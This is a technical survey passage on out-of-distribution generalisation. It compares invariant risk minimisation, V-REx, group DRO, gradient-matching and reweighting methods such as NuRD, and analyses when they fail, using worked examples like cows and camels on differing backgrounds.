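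In the example of the two countries, this penalty rules out features based on the background. Unlike IRM, it also allows label proportions to change, because $p(r \mid y)$ can stay the same while $p(y \mid r)$ changes with how common the label is, as in the earlier example of the shadow on the lung.

The prediction may still need adjusting to the new class proportions. The method in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) guarantees the same joint distribution of representation and label in every environment only if $p(y)$ does not change. It also requires the stable feature to have the same distribution within each class in every environment, a condition that *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) states explicitly. If one hospital sees more severe pneumonia than another, a representation that captures only the disease will violate the constraint.

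### The risk itself

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler comparison. Its method, V-REx, looks only at the error in each of the $m$ training environments and penalises the variance of these errors:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big).$$

If risk is measured by the error rate, the background classifier's risks of 0.2 and 0.1 sum to 0.30 and have a variance of 0.0025. The shape classifier's risks sum to 0.36 and have zero variance, so it has the lower V-REx objective when $\beta$ exceeds 24.

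The name refers to extending a trend. The background classifier's error rises from 10% to 20% as the share of animals on their usual ground falls from 90% to 80%. If that line continues until the share is 10%, the error reaches 90%. A classifier with equal errors in both countries has a flat line, so a larger shift in the same direction does not increase its error.

The same paper proves that equal risks can identify causes in a linear system. If a predictor has equal squared error across three different interventions on each input variable, it must have the true causal coefficients, because any other predictor would have to satisfy a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions. However, ten inputs would require thirty interventions. The causes must also be among the inputs, and the label must be equally noisy in every environment.

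The last condition matters in the earlier example of a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$. The noise variance there is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the causal predictor has errors of 10 and 20. The pooled ERM solution has errors of about 0.92 and 0.96. It scores better under V-REx because its errors are lower and more nearly equal, whereas IRM correctly selects the causal predictor. V-REx also did poorly in the paper's own simulations whenever the noise differed between environments.

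V-REx does better than IRM when the mix of inputs changes as well as the spurious correlation. The researchers altered Colored MNIST so that the training environments also differed in how common certain classes, digits or shades were, and tried 340 random settings for each level of imbalance. Under strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance. V-REx beat chance in 2% to 24% of trials, depending on which of these they varied, so most settings still failed.

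#### Worst-group training

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) also works with the separate risks, but does not try to make anything equal. It minimises the largest of them:

$$\min_f\ \max_{e}\ R_e(f).$$

Group DRO protects against any mixture of the training environments, because the error on a mixture is an average of the errors on its parts, but it does not protect against shifts beyond them. In the two countries, it happens to choose the shape classifier because its worst error is 18%, compared with 20% for the background classifier. If the shape classifier were wrong 21% of the time, group DRO would choose the background classifier, which is wrong 90% of the time in the third country. In the risk extrapolation paper's Colored MNIST experiment, test accuracy was 22.3% for group DRO and 68.7% for V-REx, using settings that earlier researchers had tuned on the test environment.

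The result of group DRO depends heavily on how the groups are defined. If researchers have recorded the background of each picture, they can make "cows on sand" its own group. A classifier that relies only on the background gets every picture in that group wrong, so group DRO rejects it.

### Gradients and curvature

Gradient methods compare how training on each environment would change the model. Let $g_e$ be the average gradient of the loss in environment $e$ with respect to the network's weights. Ramé and colleagues describe three earlier methods that use these averages. For two environments $A$ and $B$, IGA penalises $\|g_A - g_B\|^2$ and Fish rewards a large inner product $g_A \cdot g_B$. AND-mask updates a weight only when its gradient has the same sign across environments.

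An average can hide a difference between environments. Suppose that a background classifier is always 85% confident. For the constant term in its score, the gradient on each picture is the predicted probability of "cow" minus the true label (1 for a cow, 0 for a camel). This averages zero in both countries, but its variance is 0.16 in the first and 0.09 in the second, where large mistakes are rarer. Fishr, the method of Ramé and colleagues, compares these variances. For each weight, it computes the variance $v_e$ of the gradients of individual examples and adds the penalty

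$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|} \sum_{e} \| v_e - \bar v \|^2,$$

where $\bar v$ is the mean over environments. To save time and memory, researchers often compute it only for the final layer.

Fishr is motivated by the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If the loss is flat in environment $A$ but sharply curved in $B$, a small change in the weights that makes no difference in $A$ can ruin performance in $B$. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures this curvature. It is too large to compute for a whole network, but the gradient variances approximate its diagonal. Ramé and colleagues also show that, for the constant term, Fishr compares the mean squared errors of the environments, which makes it partly a form of V-REx. Unequal label noise should therefore be a problem for Fishr too.

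Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, fit most of these methods into one theory. They bound the error in a new environment by the training error plus terms that measure how far the derivatives of the loss differ between the training environments. IRMv1 keeps the first derivatives small, gradient matching makes them equal, and Fishr makes the second derivatives approximately equal. CORAL fits in because the second derivatives for a linear final layer depend on products of pairs of features, so matching the covariances of the features roughly matches the curvature. Their own method penalises differences in both:

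$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{e=1}^{K} \Big[ R_e + \alpha\, \|\nabla R_e - \overline{\nabla R}\|^2 + \beta\, \|H_e - \overline{H}\|_F^2 \Big].$$

Here $K$ is the number of training environments, $H_e$ is the Hessian for the final layer, and the bars mark averages over environments. Chen and colleagues calculate both derivatives from exact formulas instead of estimating them and report accuracy comparable to that of the best earlier matching methods.

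The theory assumes that the new environment is a mixture of the training environments. Any mixture of the two countries has between 80% and 90% of its animals on their usual ground, so the bound does not apply to the third country, where the correlation reverses. Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that mixtures of enough Gaussian distributions can approximate any smooth distribution. That is true when the components can be chosen freely, but a researcher with data from three or four hospitals has to use the distributions those hospitals provide.

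### New styles rather than new correlations

Recent work distinguishes correlation shift from diversity shift. In a correlation shift, the same features occur in every environment but go with different labels, as in Colored MNIST. In a diversity shift, the new environment contains things that the training data lacked, such as drawings when the model saw only photographs. *Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that IRM and V-REx beat ERM under strong correlation shift but do poorly under strong diversity shift. Its method keeps the V-REx penalty and adds small random changes to the features without changing the labels, so that the environments overlap more.

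*Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to paired inputs. The pairs are usually two altered copies of one image, but Wei and colleagues found that training on such pairs made domain generalisation worse. They instead pair images of the same class from different environments, such as a photograph and a sketch of a dog. They also alter the images more strongly and keep the representation close to that of a pretrained network.

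This helps a classifier recognise a dog in an unfamiliar style, but gives little reason to expect it to ignore a misleading background. Two cows picked at random, one from each of the two countries, have different backgrounds 26% of the time, while the shape classifier gives them different classes 30% of the time. A loss that rewards similarity within a class would therefore slightly favour the background over shape.

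### Penalties that use a recorded nuisance

When researchers have recorded the nuisance $z$ for each training example, they can penalise dependence on it directly, and a single environment is enough. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from an ideal. Let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been with nuisance value $z$ and everything else unchanged. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

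$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z \text{ and } z'.$$

Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each input, so nobody can check this condition on them. But the condition implies a testable statistical independence, whose form depends on whether the label causes the input.

Suppose the task is to predict a film's star rating from the text of a review, with genre as the nuisance. This is anticausal, since the reviewer's opinion produces the text. Fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings than fans of horror, so words of praise will be more common in reviews of romantic comedies. This difference is due entirely to the ratings, so among reviews with the same rating, words of praise that do not otherwise depend on genre are equally common in every genre. An invariant predictor therefore satisfies $r \perp z \mid y$, meaning that $r$ is independent of the genre $z$ given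 the rating $y$.

Now suppose the task is to predict how many "helpful" votes a product review will get, with the review's sentiment as the nuisance. Here the text causes the label. Perhaps book reviews are more positive than others, and book buyers also vote more readily. If a review's level of detail is still unrelated to its sentiment, a predictor based on detail satisfies $r \perp z$, but it will usually violate the conditional version. A review with many votes but little detail is more likely to be about a book, and hence to be positive, so fixing the number of votes creates a link between detail and sentiment.

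The causal case above assumes that the correlation between sentiment and votes has a common cause, the type of product. Veitch and colleagues show that if the correlation arises instead because both affected which reviews entered the dataset, the conditional version is right again, provided the link between sentiment and votes is purely spurious.

#### A perfect predictor that the wrong penalty rejects

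Let the label be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the nuisance agree with it 90% of the time, and let the representation be the label itself, $r = y$. No predictor could be better or more stable. Yet

$$P(r = 1 \mid z = 1) = 0.9, \qquad P(r = 1 \mid z = 0) = 0.1,$$

so a penalty that requires $r \perp z$ rejects it. The cost is large. A prediction that is independent of $z$ must output 1 equally often for both values of $z$, and then it can be right at most 60% of the time.

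The conditional penalty does not penalise $r = y$, because $r$ is always 1 among examples with $y = 1$ and always 0 among those with $y = 0$, whatever the nuisance is. It does penalise $r = z$, which still varies with the nuisance after the label is fixed.

Veitch and colleagues enforce either condition with the MMD. One penalty compares $r$ between the two values of $z$ over all examples, while the conditional penalty does so separately for each label and adds the results. In their experiments on text, the penalty that matched the causal direction worked better. For an anticausal task, they attached a meaningless suffix to "the" and "a" as an artificial nuisance and then switched it in test reviews. The conditional penalty reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%. The unconditional penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and lowered accuracy when it was strong enough to help. In another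 anticausal task, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was without a penalty.

Satisfying either condition does not prove counterfactual invariance. Both conditions concern averages over many examples, so a predictor can satisfy them even if its output for an individual input still changes when the nuisance changes.

#### Reweighting before applying the penalty

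Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, make the unconditional penalty safe in the anticausal case. They call the recorded nuisance an auxiliary label, because training needs it but prediction does not. Each example gets the weight

$$u(y, z) = \frac{p(y)\,p(z)}{p(y, z)},$$

which makes label and nuisance independent in the weighted data. In the example above, the two combinations in which they agree each have probability 0.45 and get a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. The other two each have probability 0.05 and get a weight of 5. After weighting, $P(r = 1 \mid z)$ is 0.5 for both values of $z$, so $r = y$ passes. The method minimises the weighted loss plus a weighted MMD penalty between the representations for $z = 0$ and $z = 1$. (NuRD imposes a different independence under such a distribution, which a later section explains.)

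With unlimited data, the weights alone would be enough. In a finite sample, a few examples with large weights can dominate the result, and the penalty reduces this problem by ruling out predictors that depend on the nuisance. Makar and colleagues tested the combination on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. They left out women without pneumonia until 90% of the women in the training data had the disease and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test data, half of the women and half of the men had pneumonia.

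| Training method | AUC, same correlation as in training | AUC, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Unconditional penalty, no weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional penalty, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and unconditional penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

These are averages over only five runs, and some of the differences are small. The conditional penalty is correct in theory here, but its score is modest. Makar and colleagues suspect this is because dividing each training batch by label as well as by nuisance leaves too few examples for a reliable estimate.

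*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) makes the same causal assumptions but intervenes at prediction time instead of during training. One of its examples is predicting a person's occupation from a short biography, where names and pronouns reveal gender. A language model rewrites the biography, changing only the gender, to approximate the missing $X(z')$. Like the penalties, this method addresses a correlation shift, and it requires someone to name the shortcut and its possible values in advance.

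## When do methods that compare environments fail?

IRM did well on Colored MNIST, where colour is the only spurious feature and its reliability differs between the training environments by design. In harder problems, spurious features can vary in many directions at once, and a large network can achieve a low penalty in many ways without becoming invariant.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse IRM in a simple Gaussian model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and two groups of features depend on it:

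$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e, \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The invariant features $z_c$ have the same $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ in every environment, while the corresponding values for the $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ change between environments. Each input is an invertible mixture of the two groups of features. The learner has unlimited data from $E$ training environments, so any failure comes from the objective, not sampling error.

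If the mixture and the representation are linear, the best predictor that uses only $z_c$ solves the IRM problem exactly when the number of environments $E$ exceeds the number of spurious dimensions $d_e$, apart from coincidental choices of the means. With 100 spurious dimensions, IRM therefore needs 101 environments. If there were also ten invariant dimensions, Theorem 9 would require 112, but it does not show what goes wrong with fewer.

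IRM can select background features even when each feature's link to the label changes between environments. Suppose the background of each picture is described by its greenness $g$ and wetness $w$, which are independent and normally distributed within each class, with variance 1. For cows, their means are (3, 1) in one country and (1, 2) in another. For camels, they are (−3, −1) and (−1, −2). The combination $g + 2w$ has a mean of 5 for cows, a mean of −5 for camels and a variance of 5 in both countries. With equally common classes, the best classifier multiplies this feature by twice its mean for cows divided by its variance, which is 2 in each country. A representation that contains $g + 2w$ therefore satisfies the IRM constraint, and IRM selects it over the animal's shape alone because it gives a lower error.

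The general proof constructs the same kind of feature. It picks a direction $p$ of length 1 such that

$$p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\, \tilde\mu \quad \text{in every training environment},$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is a fixed number. The feature $p^\top z_e$ then has mean $y\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. Both change between environments, but the best coefficient is always $2\tilde\mu$. Finding $p$ means solving one linear equation per environment with $d_e$ unknowns, which is possible if $E \le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent. One more environment usually makes the equations inconsistent. In a third country with means (2, 2), for instance, $g + 2w$ has a mean of 6 and a best coefficient of 2.4, so it no longer passes.

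The misleading feature can be a strong predictor. A classifier based on $g + 2w$ alone is 98.7% accurate in the first two countries, compared with 82% for the earlier shape classifier, but only 1.3% accurate in a country where the signs reverse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that predictors like this, which use only environmental features, exist in general when $E \le d_e$ and the combined feature is informative enough. They extend their results to V-REx and similar objectives.

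Later methods extract more information from each environment. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) introduces invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR). One version, ISR-Mean, compares the average of each class across environments and removes the directions in which these averages move. In the example, the cows' average moves from (3, 1) to (1, 2). Removing that direction leaves $g + 2w$ again, so ISR-Mean needs the third country too. But it computes the answer directly, without local minima, and can start from the features of an existing network. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) extends it to $k$ classes, where each environment supplies $k$ averages.

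Another version, ISR-Cov, compares spreads. If $\sigma_e$ differs between two environments, the spread changes in all the environmental directions, and the directions where it stays the same are invariant. This would fail in the example because the variance is 1 in both countries. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, match feature distributions in repeated steps. They prove that, in a variant of the Gaussian model, this succeeds with far fewer environments than IRM or ERM.

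Two papers aim to recover the causal structure itself. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) treats each environment as an intervention on several hidden factors, and the number of environments it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. This is plausible because seven environments allow 128 patterns of "changed" and "unchanged", enough to give each of 100 factors its own pattern. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) needs only two environments besides a base one.

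| Method or result | Environments needed | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISR-Mean | $d_e + 1$ | Class averages move in every spurious direction |
| ISR with $k$ classes | About $d_e/k + 1$ | Averages of different classes move in different directions |
| ISR-Cov | A fixed number | The spread of the spurious features changes |
| Iterative feature matching | Of order $\log d_e$ | The data follow a variant of the Gaussian model |
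| *Beyond identifiability* | Of order $\log d$ for $d$ hidden factors | A linear model links the factors, and environments are interventions on them |
| *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* | Two, plus a base environment | The causal variables are measured, and their mechanisms are invertible and fixed |

### Nonlinear representations

A nonlinear representation can treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this in their Theorem 6.1 to construct a predictor that looks invariant in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere. In the simplified version, where every $\sigma_e$ is 1, the construction places a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, with $\epsilon > 1$, around the mean of $z_e$ for each label in each training environment. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the invariant features. Outside, it outputs all the features, and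 the classifier on top is the one ERM would produce.

Almost no training data lie outside the balls. With 100 environmental dimensions and $\epsilon = 2$, the fraction is at most $e^{-12.5}$, or about one input in 270,000. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction, so it is practically zero.

Now take a new environment whose mean is at least $(\sqrt{\epsilon} + \delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ away from the centre of every ball. The predictor then agrees with ERM on all but a fraction

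$$q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}\, e^{-\delta^2}$$

of the inputs. For ten training environments and $\delta = 3$, $q$ is about 0.0005. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, the error rate exceeds $0.975 - q$, or about 97.4%. This last step assumes that the ERM classifier works reasonably well in each training environment.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and nearly minimises the objective, but not that gradient descent finds it. The new environment must also be distant. In this example, it is 44 standard deviations from each centre, or about 4.4 per dimension. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that training environments covering the whole space would prevent the failure, but argue that ERM would then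 do just as well.

One response is to restrict how new environments can differ. Kamath and colleagues consider families of distributions controlled by a few parameters, such as how reliably colour predicts the label in Colored MNIST. Suppose the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters, which means that their values in a small region determine them everywhere. Then almost any two environments are enough to determine which predictors are invariant across the whole family. Kamath and colleagues also show that continuity alone is not enough, by constructing a continuous family in which a predictor can be invariant across infinitely many training environments but not across the whole family.

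Another reply is to assume that environments are random draws. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork and colleagues, 2025) defines a "domain shattering dimension" that determines how many randomly sampled domains a learner needs to perform reasonably well across a whole family of domains. The paper relates this quantity to the VC dimension, the standard measure of how flexible a class of models is, and shows that any class learnable from one distribution is also learnable in this setting. However, hospitals that agree to share data, for example, are seldom a random sample of all hospitals.

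In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026), Zheng gives the number of examples each domain must supply in the form $a/E + b$, where $E$ is the number of domains. This number falls as domains are added, but never below $b$. The resulting bound on the error in new domains includes a distance between the training and test distributions, which more training data cannot reduce. For the third country, where the background's link to the animal reverses, this distance term alone is at least 1.6 times the largest possible loss, so the bound gives no information there. Zheng's bounds for small samples, in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026), contain a similar term.

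Keeping a shortcut does not always hurt, as the example of the two countries showed. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) proves for a two-feature model that once ERM follows the shortcut, it does worse than the stable feature only where the shortcut is less reliable.

### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

IRMv1's looser test can do harm even with the right environments. Kamath and colleagues show this with the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. The digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment, and the colour disagrees with probability $\beta$, which is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other, so the digit is the better predictor.

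By symmetry, two numbers describe the predictors of interest: the output $a$ when digit and colour both indicate the positive class, and the output $b$ when only the digit does. For squared error, the scalar test behind IRMv1 becomes

$$0.9a^2 + 0.1b^2 - 0.9a + 0.1b + \beta\,(b-a)\big(0.8(a+b) - 1\big) = 0.$$

If the equation holds for two different values of $\beta$, the last term and the rest must each be zero, so it holds for every $\beta$ and further environments of this kind add no new condition. There are four solutions. Two ignore colour ($a = b = 0$ and $a = b = 0.8$), and two use it, with outputs of 0.956 and 0.294 in either order. The scalar version selects the solution with $a = 0.956$ because it has the lowest training loss.

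| Predictor | $a$, $b$ | Loss, $\beta = 0.2$ | Loss, $\beta = 0.25$ | Loss, $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94, 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar version | 0.96, 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The loss here is half the mean squared error. The scalar version relies on colour more than ERM does, and it does worse when the colours reverse. Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ makes IRMv1 worse, because its solution moves from the ERM solution towards the scalar one. All three predictors choose the class that the digit indicates and are wrong 10% of the time, so only their confidence is affected.

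More training environments help only if they make colour nearly useless on average, with a mean $\beta$ between 0.29 and 0.71. In experiments with neural networks on images, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM in this setting but was not clearly worse. The failure was clearer in a network that processed the grey image and the colour separately.

Solving the exact problem would avoid this gap, but other difficulties would remain. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features each have a stable link to the label when used alone, but one of them is often zero, and therefore uninformative, in some environments. If that feature is rarely zero in training, IRM chooses it, even though the other has a lower worst-case loss.

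Exact constraints are also sensitive to sampling error. Kamath and colleagues imitated this error by shifting the disagreement rates in three environments by at most 0.005. After the shift, the only predictor they found that satisfied the scalar constraint exactly was the one that always outputs zero. So although $\lambda$ has to be large for the penalty to matter, it cannot be increased without limit on a fixed dataset.

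### Environments that are too alike or divided along the wrong line

Ten similar hospitals may reveal less than two very different ones. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure the difference by a number $\gamma$, roughly the largest gap between environments in the average value of a spurious feature once the invariant features are known. In their linear model, identical spurious links make $\gamma$ zero, and then no amount of data can identify the invariant features. If $\gamma$ is positive and the environments differ in every spurious direction, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

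$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2},$$

where $k$ of the $d$ feature dimensions are invariant. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, while doubling the gap between them cuts it to a quarter.

The simulation results were consistent with this. The researchers' method found 20% of the invariant features when $\gamma$ was 0.1 and 100% when it was 0.6. The image benchmarks are harder to interpret. When colour was equally reliable in both training environments of Colored MNIST, IRM's accuracy on its worst group of images was 61% and ERM's was 54%. When colour's reliability differed greatly between the environments, the figures were 84% and 76%. IRM's lead was about the same in both cases, although comparing the environments should have revealed nothing about colour in the first.

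On Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the "diverse" setting also removed the bias that the environments had shared. ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 68% to 84% and IRM's from 74% to 86%, so most of the gain did not depend on the penalty.

Diverse environments do not guarantee an efficient algorithm either. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two environments in which exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate amount of data. No fast algorithm succeeds on these problems if an unproven assumption about the difficulty of a related search problem holds.

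Dividing the data by the wrong factor has the same effect as having identical environments. Suppose the cow and camel pictures are labelled by camera but not by country, and each of the two cameras took half its pictures in each country. Then 85% of the animals in each camera's pictures stand on their usual ground. A background classifier with 85% confidence has the same error and the same best scale for both cameras, so IRM and V-REx both accept it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a spurious feature can look invariant when environments do not vary the right nuisance. Researchers who know the nuisance can use its values as environment labels, as a later section discusses.

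With few environments, several sets of features may also pass the test for invariance. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives examples in which two sets are invariant across two environments, but only one remains invariant when a third environment is added. The remaining set is the smaller one in one example and the larger one in another, so always choosing the smaller set is unsafe. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that the direct causes of the label are the smallest invariant set, but only if the environments meet two further conditions. Adding other variables to the causes also preserves invariance, as long as none is an effect of the label.

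### When the stable feature already determines the label

The label noise in Colored MNIST makes the task easier for IRM in one respect. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) point out that people usually label a picture by the object alone, so the stable features contain all the information the input has about the label. IRM did no better than ERM on a version of Colored MNIST labelled by the digit alone.

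Suppose a stable feature $s$ is 0 or 1, the label equals $s$, and a shortcut $t$ is a copy of $s$ that is sometimes wrong. A classifier that outputs 1 when $s + 0.9t > 0.95$ is right for all four combinations of $s$ and $t$. Its error rate is zero in every environment where $t$ is 0 or 1, so it satisfies the IRM constraint for classification error however many of these environments there are. But if $t$ reaches 3 in a new environment, the classifier outputs 1 even when $s = 0$.

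Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which favours representations that carry as little information as possible while still predicting the label. The pair $(s, t)$ has higher entropy than $s$ alone, so the bottleneck selects $s$. In practice, they penalise the variance of the model's output by adding it to the IRMv1 objective. On a linear test problem with three environments, the error was 42% for ERM and 45% for IRM, and adding the bottleneck to either method reduced it to zero. On a different problem in the same collection, all four methods stayed near chance.

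Adding an information bottleneck to the invariance constraint works only under certain assumptions. Every value of the stable features in a new environment must already have occurred in training. Otherwise, when a gap separates the training classes, many boundaries fit equally well and no algorithm can tell which is right. The proof for fully informative stable features also assumes that the spurious features in training are a linear function of the stable ones plus independent noise. The invariance constraint is still needed, because if the label depends on two stable bits and a single spurious bit predicts it better, the bottleneck alone would select the spurious bit.

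*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) warns of the opposite danger, that a penalty may discard stable information. It identifies two necessary conditions for success. The predictor must be optimal in every training environment, and the representation must preserve all the information in the stable features. Many existing penalties promote other conditions, which would be sufficient if combined with optimality in training. Nobody can verify those conditions with few environments, and promoting them may violate the necessary ones. The paper's method aligns environments within subspaces while trying to preserve the stable information. The argument fits tasks where the stable features are fully informative. The first condition cannot hold in the original two countries, because the best predictor follows the animal's shape in the first and the background in the second.

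### Networks that fit the training data perfectly

Large networks often interpolate, meaning that they classify every training example correctly. When the loss is close to zero in every environment, the variance that V-REx penalises is also close to zero, and so are the gradients that IRMv1 uses. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that the problem goes beyond particular penalties. They study linear classifiers in two environments where

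$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c + y\theta\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

The core direction $\mu_c$ is stable, and $\theta$, which lies between −1 and 1, sets the strength and sign of the spurious direction $\mu_s$. Dimensions far outnumber examples. For suitable signal strengths, any learning rule that separates the training data by a given margin, however small, has a worst-case error of at least 50% with 99% probability. An invariant classifier that interpolates the training data exists, but no algorithm can reliably find it from that data.

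The proof first shows that only combinations of the training examples matter, because in so many dimensions any other component of the classifier is nearly orthogonal to $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$. To fit the examples from an environment with $\theta = 1$, the classifier must give them positive total weight, and this adds some of $\mu_s$ to the classifier. If $\theta$ is also positive in the other environment, fitting its examples adds more of $\mu_s$.

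Wald and colleagues propose a fix that does not try to fit every training example. It trains a separate classifier for each environment on half the data, then uses the other half to combine the two under an invariance constraint. Suppose $\theta$ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Apart from noise, the two classifiers point along $\mu_c + \mu_s$ and $\mu_c + 0.5\mu_s$. Subtracting half of the first from the second leaves $0.5\mu_c$, which contains no spurious part. The subtraction gives the first environment's training examples negative weight, which an interpolating classifier could not do. The method works because its final step fits only two numbers. It requires enough held-out data, sufficiently strong signals and environments whose values of $\theta$ clearly differ.

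In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRMv1, V-REx, MMD, CORAL and group DRO all had better worst-case accuracy than ERM in low dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, all five began to interpolate the training data and lost most of their advantage, and IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM. The two-stage method remained robust.

The theorem covers linear models and shows that bad cases exist, so it does not imply that every large network must fail. When the environments are equal in size, it also requires the core signal to be much weaker than the spurious one. But Wald and colleagues found the same pattern on Waterbirds, where they trained linear classifiers on random features computed from a pretrained network's output. A penalty on the difference in false negative rates between land and water backgrounds worked until there were about 1,000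 features, when the classifier began to fit the training data perfectly. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the difference by an average of 20%, regardless of the number of features.

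## How does reweighting the data remove the nuisance's influence?

Methods that compare environments must infer which features are unstable from differences between datasets, and those differences are often too few or too small. Researchers who already know the nuisance can skip that inference. NuRD, the method of Puli and colleagues, uses the recorded nuisance to estimate what the data would look like if nuisance and label were independent, then learns a representation from this randomised data. The choice of representation needs care, because a model trained on randomised data can still do worse than guessing when a new environment links the nuisance to the label differently.

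### Weights that break the link

NuRD assumes that all environments belong to the family introduced earlier, $p(y)\, p_D(z \mid y)\, p(x \mid y, z)$, in which only the link between nuisance and label changes. Puli and colleagues call it the nuisance-varying family. The nuisance-randomised distribution is the member of this family in which the background does not depend on the animal:

$$p_{\perp}(y, z, x) = p(y)\, p_{\mathrm{tr}}(z)\, p(x \mid y, z).$$

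Here $p_{\mathrm{tr}}(z)$ is the distribution of the nuisance in the training data. Any other fixed distribution of backgrounds would also make the label and the background independent, but this one is the easiest to obtain from the available data.

To get there, write the training distribution as $p_{\mathrm{tr}}(z)\, p_{\mathrm{tr}}(y \mid z)\, p(x \mid y, z)$ and divide. Two of the three factors cancel:

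$$\frac{p_{\perp}(y, z, x)}{p_{\mathrm{tr}}(y, z, x)} = \frac{p(y)}{p_{\mathrm{tr}}(y \mid z)}.$$

Weighting each training example by this ratio makes averages over the training data estimate averages under $p_{\perp}$. The factor $p(x \mid y, z)$ cancels, so there is no need to model how an animal and a background produce a picture. The division requires every label to occur with every value of the nuisance, a condition called overlap. A later section covers what happens without it.

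A sample of 100 pictures from the country where 80% of animals stand on their usual ground has 40 cows on grass, 10 cows on sand, 40 camels on sand and 10 camels on grass. A cow on grass has $p(y) = 0.5$ and $p_{\mathrm{tr}}(y \mid z) = 0.8$, so its weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. A cow on sand gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. After weighting, each of the four combinations counts as 25 pictures, so the ground no longer predicts the animal.

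The unequal weights make averages noisier. By the usual formula for effective sample size (the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares), the 100 weighted pictures are worth about 64 equally weighted ones, or only 36 if the correlation is 90%. Discarding pictures until all four combinations are equally common would also make animal and background independent, but it would leave 40 pictures in the first case (ten of each combination) and 20 in the second (five of each).

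Giving cows and camels equal total weight is a more common precaution, but it is not enough, because it leaves the distribution of backgrounds within each class unchanged. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can even make the nuisance less balanced. In the paper's example, a quarter of the data is positive. The nuisance is present in all of the positive data and a third of the negative data, so it is present in half of the data overall. Giving the two classes equal weight raises that share to two thirds.

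#### Estimating the weights

Makar and colleagues use the same weights, written as $p(y)p(z)/p(y,z)$. When the nuisance has only a few values, counting is enough to estimate either form. The form $p(y)/p_{\mathrm{tr}}(y \mid z)$ is useful when the nuisance is an image, because a neural network can estimate $p_{\mathrm{tr}}(y \mid z)$ by learning to predict the label from that image alone. Puli and colleagues use the border of a photograph as the nuisance in one experiment and the parts of a chest X-ray outside the lungs in another, so nobody has to label every background by hand. The nuisance can also be a physical measurement. Puli, Gandrakota and colleagues (2022) propose NuRD for detecting anomalies in particle physics, where detector conditions are among the nuisances.

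A network that predicts labels from borders can memorise its training examples, giving the correct label of every training picture a probability close to 1. If the two labels are equally common, every weight is then about 0.5/1 = 0.5. Equal weights leave the spurious correlation unchanged.

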